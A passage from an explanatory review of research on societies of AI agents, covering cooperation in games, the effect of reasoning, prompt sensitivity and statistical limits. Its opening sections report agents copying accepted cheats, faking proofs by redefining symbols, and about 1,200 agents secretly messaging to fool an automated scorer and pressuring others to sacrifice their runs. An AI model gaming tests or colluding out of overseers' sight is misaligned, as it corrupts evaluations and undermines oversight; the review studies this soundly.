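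About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, with each team position counted once per round. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Cheats also spread when no experimenter plants them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of results. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones there.

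### Agents that gave up their own task

Neighbours can also persuade an agent to act against its own interests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together to find ways to fool the automated scorer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), progress often relied on agents that risked failing their own task to gain information for the "collective". Some ended their own runs this way. Others recruited agents and put considerable pressure on them to volunteer.

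The sacrifice was often small. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed they could no longer pass. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". An agent that expects to score zero has nothing to lose by helping others, so these cases are weaker evidence of altruism than a gift of food from an agent that needs it.

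i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the models agreeable and easy to persuade, human writing contains many examples of self-sacrifice, and some training methods reward agents for a shared result. The recruiters' pressure fits the first explanation best, but nobody has tested the three against one another.

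It is also unclear how much the group changed its members. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already inclined to misbehave, as well as encouraging them. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the agents did not choose what they saw.

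### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Some models reason at length before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics and planning, but two studies from 2025 found that it can make them more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in one-round games. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

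| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Defecting is the standard answer in a single round, so the reasoning models may have worked it out. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in more than reasoning, because they are separate models with different training. The effect was small in Claude, where extended thinking is an optional feature of a single model.

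Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. When they made it answer a series of sub-questions first, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. The model wrote these sub-questions itself, and one published series ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the steps were not always neutral. Still, the result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that removing explicit reasoning often raised cooperation.

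In ten-round games, reasoning models also affected their partners. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four agents running o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o's contributions then fell over time, while o1's rose somewhat. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A selfish model can therefore earn more than its neighbors while lowering the whole group's earnings.

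*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, in which seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then contributed up to 20 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 9.2 for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini. About 69% of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or less.

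The same study has a contrary result for OpenAI's o3-mini, which can reason at low, medium or high effort. Its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 a round. Each agent earns 40 if nobody contributes or punishes, so the high-effort agents earned less than complete free-riders would have. They used more punishment relative to reward, and each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

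### Newer models

*CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation between agents, cites the two studies as evidence that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. Results from newer models do not support this as a general rule.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "Thinking" version 26.5%, a far smaller gap than Li and Shirado found with Gemini 2.0.

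Cooperation rates also moved in opposite directions between Google's and OpenAI's older and newer models. Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Part of OpenAI's fall may reflect the small size of the models compared, since the larger and more recent GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Rates vary so much within one company that the developer is a poor predictor of how its next model will behave.

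Two cooperative models behaved differently in the last of ten rounds, when a partner could no longer punish defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. This difference would not appear in a society with no known end, but in one with a fixed end date, cooperation might collapse on the last day.

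de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, also found that newer reasoning models cooperate selectively. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round games against scripted partners and based their choices mainly on the partner's behavior and reputation. In a control game where cooperating is always best for the player, they cooperated nearly every time, while older models without reasoning made more mistakes. This suggests that the older models' choices did not always reflect an understanding of the payoffs.

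### Comparing model and company with persona and memory

Each of these influences can change behavior almost completely in some experiments. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 lowered cooperation in the public goods game by 76 percentage points. Replacing fair personas with selfish ones lowered it by about 90 points in an earlier study of GPT agents, and lengthening Llama-3.3-70B's visible history from 1 round to 80 lowered it by 93 points in the trust game. Researchers often choose extreme settings, so these maximum effects cannot show which influence is strongest in general. Comparing two influences fairly requires varying both in the same experiment.

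De Melo and colleagues' first study, which used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5, is the largest such comparison of the partner's effect on cooperation with the model's. The scripted partner was either generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to tempt the other player into continuing. The researchers also gave the partner a good, bad or unknown reputation and showed the models pictures of its facial expression. They estimated how much of the variation in cooperation each factor explained after accounting for the other factors.

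| Factor | Share of remaining variation explained |
|---|---|
| Partner's strategy | 55.5% |
| Partner's reputation | 18.4% |
| Which player: one of the three models, or a person | 4.6% |
| Partner's facial expression | 3.6% |

The partner's conduct mattered far more than the model here, but the three models had fairly similar averages, between 43% and 57%, while the partners were designed to behave in opposite ways. The choice of model would have explained more if the comparison had included a model such as GPT-5 Nano.

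Where researchers varied both the model and the starting instructions, the model often mattered more. In Gupta and colleagues' richer fishing world, the model explained far more of the variation in survival time than the starting norm did. But a strong enough persona can erase differences between models. An agreeableness score of 1 made both GPT-4o and GPT-5 defect against everyone. The model also helps determine whether a longer remembered history reduces cooperation, since some of Liu and colleagues' models kept cooperating in games where others stopped.

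Emergence World allows a rough comparison of model and role. The risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok ran it in the Grok world, and in 0.07% when Claude ran it in the mixed world. But agents on the same model differed widely. Among the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, the rate was 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. Anchor, the conflict mediator, had the lowest rate of the three even though its prompt encouraged confrontation most openly. So neither the model nor the wording of the role predicts how an individual agent will behave after days among the same neighbors.

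## How far the findings can be trusted

Most of the results so far come from a single prompt wording, a few runs, and models that have since been replaced. Any of these can produce a difference that looks like an effect of personality, memory or scarcity.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much a prompt's layout matters. Two agents with the same persona, a strategic player that wants to maximize its payoff, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a descriptive bulleted list, or a table of labels and values, and ran each version 30 times.

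With GPT-5.2, agents given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt displayed past rounds and whether the game's instructions described the moves in neutral terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk.

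The same team published fuller figures in October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The table shows the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
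| Persona layout | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Display of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

All four gaps in the first row are statistically significant, but in the last row only GPT-5.2's is. Findings about assigned personality are therefore the most open to doubt, because an experiment that uses one prompt layout cannot separate the effect of the trait from the effect of how the prompt presents it. Findings about history length look safer in this respect, although Ye and colleagues tested histories of no more than ten rounds.

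If the program could not read a model's reply after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable replies would appear to reduce cooperation. This could distort small differences but is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers match their claims to the checks they have run. A study exploring what might happen needs modest checks, one explaining why it happens needs more, and one advising on policy needs the most. Before seeing any results, researchers should decide which details to vary and how to judge whether the finding holds. They should test several alternatives for each detail, and they should test several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

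The team's own results show that such checks also need repeating. Both papers simulate a social network of 100 agents and measure how much agents interact with others who share their opinion. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents more posts strengthened this tendency, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, making agents active more often strengthened it, while showing them more posts had no significant effect.

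### How interaction amplifies small differences

The October study also tested GPT-5.2 against simple programs such as tit for tat. In those games, switching the persona's layout from a paragraph to a list changed cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. The effect was also larger between agents than against programs for the Claude and Gemini models, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

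A simplified example shows how small differences in individual behavior can be amplified. Suppose two agents play grim trigger, so that one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each agent defects by accident in 2% of rounds, the chance that neither has done so after ten rounds is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If the accident rate is 10%, that chance is 0.90²⁰, or 12%. An 8-point difference in the accident rate therefore produces a 55-point difference in the share of pairs still cooperating. If the agents forgave defections, the difference would shrink instead.

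Chance events spread in the same way. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) placed 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in a row of positions numbered 0 to 15 and let them move repeatedly. Position 0 paid a bonus, a competing reward peaked at position 12, and agents earned a little extra for standing with their neighbors. Qian tested nine combinations of bonus and reward, running each eight times.

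The agents gathered close together in every run. When the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, all 20 agents stood on position 0 in all eight runs. But in one combination, where the bonus was 6 and the highest competing reward was 8.4, seven groups settled at average positions between 10 and 14.6, and the eighth settled at 0.3. These eight runs had identical rules and differed only by chance.

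Qian's experiment shows that a group can behave almost identically from run to run in one setting and unpredictably in a neighboring one. Its agents chose positions, not whether to cooperate, so it does not show where such thresholds lie in a social dilemma. Three of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude societies grew more cooperative and two did not, so they may have been close to such a threshold.

### What one run or five runs can establish

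Qian's results near the threshold suggest that a society can have a one-in-eight chance of ending differently from usual. At that rate, the middle column below gives the probability that none of a study's runs would end differently. If all runs end the same way, the last column gives the highest true rate of other outcomes that cannot be ruled out with 95% confidence.

| Number of runs | Chance of missing a one-in-eight outcome | Rate of other outcomes still possible |
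|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 3 | 67% | 63% |
| 5 | 51% | 45% |
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 30 | 2% | 10% |

For n runs, the middle column is (7/8)ⁿ and the last is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Five runs could therefore give identical results even if the society would end differently almost half of the time.

Comparing two conditions is also hard with five runs each. If groups survive in four of five runs under one rule and one of five under another, a gap at least that large would arise about 21% of the time even if the rules made no difference. A gap of five to none would arise only 0.8% of the time. In Borah's experiment, GPT-5's groups survived all five runs among equals and none under a king, which is convincing. Survivals among o3's groups fell from five to two when they had a boss, but chance alone would produce a gap that large 17% of the time, so that result is not convincing.

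Adding rounds to a simulation does not make up for having few runs, because all the rounds in a run share one history. In Liu and colleagues' study, three runs of a 500-round game therefore provide three independent results, not 1,500. Some outcomes vary little between runs, as most measured features did in Alisch and colleagues' ten repetitions of one society. But researchers can learn this only by repeating the run, so the peak in trade in the Survival Arena and the published figures from Emergence World remain uncertain.

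### Human averages without human individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with agents in place of people. About 600 players on a network played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. The network was either a grid, where everyone had four neighbors, or irregular, where players had between 2 and 16. In a control version, the program reshuffled the neighbors every round.

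The researchers first compared nine open models on the grid and chose a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation came closest to people's. As in the human experiment, its cooperation fell early and then leveled off. The table compares average cooperation rates in percent. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
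|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 | 29.1 | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Irregular | 40.5 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Irregular, reshuffled | 32.2 | 36.1 | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages for people and agents are 4 to 9 points apart, and part of this agreement comes from picking the best of nine models. Individuals match less well, because some people cooperated often and others rarely, while most agents on a grid behaved much alike.

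The agents also responded to their neighbors differently than people do. On the fixed grid, the probability that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating was, on average, 39 percentage points away from the human figure. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced this error to 25 points. So the group reached a roughly human average through decisions that people would not have made. A simulation like this could mispredict the effect of a new rule, because that effect depends on how individuals respond.

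Describing real people's preferences to a model can make it behave more like them. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75% of a growing pot. They gave eight models profiles of human participants based on how much weight each person put on others' welfare. This reduced the models' distance from human behavior by an average of 25% in one version of the game and 36% in another. In the first version, however, an agent that tossed a coin at every turn still resembled people more than six of the eight models did.

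### Models of people or evidence about AI

The agents' failure to resemble people matters only for studies that use them as stand-ins for humans. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, distinguish such studies from research on how AI agents themselves behave. Lee and colleagues argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, because agents working for different owners will increasingly deal with one another. For that research, a finding that agents cooperate less when they have longer memories is important whether or not people do the same.

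The distinction also changes what a fragile result means. If a bulleted list makes simulated citizens selfish, the simulation has failed as a model of citizens, but a company that sees the same effect in its purchasing agents has learned something about its product. For the results to be good evidence about AI, though, the tested agents must have models, instructions, tools and incentives similar to those of the agents people will use. Agents playing ten rounds of a game for imaginary points are not very similar in these respects.

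### When a model does the labeling

Many measurements of cooperation, deception or altruism are labels assigned by another language model. Zhou and colleagues' audit of 576 simulation studies gives some indication of how reliable such labels are. They asked six models whether each experiment's prompt steered agents towards a particular result, and compared the models' answers with human judgements on 33 simulations.

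They measured how well the models agreed with people using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, with an average of 0.49. If half of the prompts contained steering and the models flagged half, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that the models agreed with people about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The overall finding also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra classified 28% of the prompts as free of steering, and Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 73% that way.

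The models' errors were also systematic. They often flagged prompts that merely assigned Big Five traits, which the human judges accepted. A comparison between two conditions can still be valid if such errors affect both equally, but not if one condition contains more of the text that causes them. This is a particular concern for labels such as the AI Anthropologist's in TerraLingua, where agents in different conditions wrote different kinds of text.

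### Agents that recognize the experiment

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall what players are supposed to do. Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models the instructions from the 576 studies and asked what each experiment was testing. The models answered correctly in 65% of cases overall, with 91% for public goods and common-pool resources and 25% for open-ended societies. Older models had scored 51% in an earlier check, and Zhou and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the problem grows with capability. But the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so a different mix of experiments may explain some of the increase.

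A model that recognizes an experiment when asked may not think about it while playing, but there is some evidence that recognition affects the results. Zhou and colleagues repeated a study of friendships and enmities among three agents. Sociological theory predicts that these relationships will settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61% of groups fitted the theory, compared with 34% when agents had to work this out from conversation. The new version also gave the agents more varied characters, so recognition may account for only part of the drop.

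Researchers try to disguise the games by giving the moves neutral names. Liu and colleagues called them A0 and A1, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called them green and brown. But a capable model can still identify the game from its payoffs.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word, and whole populations came to agree on one. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may have recognized a well-known game and reproduced its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli accept that training data could spoil some experiments but argue that it alone cannot explain these results.

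Their defense is stronger for conventions than for social dilemmas. An agent that knows the textbook answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma can simply play it, but an agent that knows groups usually agree on a word still has to work out which word the others will pick.

### Old models and small ones

Many of the tested models were out of date by late 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues base their account of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on a study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. The Social Particle Swarm used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and TerraLingua used a 32-billion-parameter model. By September 2026, Andon Labs was testing GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in its vending business.

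Behavior can change between model versions released only months apart. In one version of Saponara and colleagues' centipede game, where the last turn offers an equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always ended the game from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected a tendency to please users. They tested the models without reasoning, so the difference may not hold for agents that reason before acting.

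Small models can also mislead because they may not understand the task. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded less than 23% of the time on the comprehension test given to the human participants, while most of the other models scored above 97%. Qian had earlier given the 16-position task to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its agents stayed scattered as if at random under every combination of rewards, whereas the Claude agents always gathered. A researcher who tested only the small model would have concluded that incentives have no effect.

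### Replies from researchers who defend the method

One defense of these simulations is that every method is sensitive to details. Results from human experiments also depend on who takes part and how researchers phrase the questions. Ye and colleagues agree, but argue that other fields have standard checks for this and that simulations with language models need their own.

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, go further and argue that unpredictability is "a feature to be embraced", because real societies also develop in ways nobody planned. This is a good reason to build open-ended worlds and look for surprises in them. A single run can show that agents can form a cartel or starve in a false panic, but not what caused the event or how often it would recur. Answering those questions takes more runs when the world is unpredictable.

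Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues think that agents cannot replace human participants, but that simulations checked against human data could help researchers explore larger groups or conditions that are hard to test with people.

Another objection is that thorough checks cost too much, especially for small laboratories. Ye and colleagues reply that exploratory studies need fewer checks, and that researchers can concentrate on the details most likely to affect their claim. The cost can be modest for small worlds. Qian, an independent researcher, paid $138.76 for the whole project, including the 72 runs, 32 further population runs and a separate set of market experiments. Repeating a 15-day town simulation 30 times would take far more model calls.
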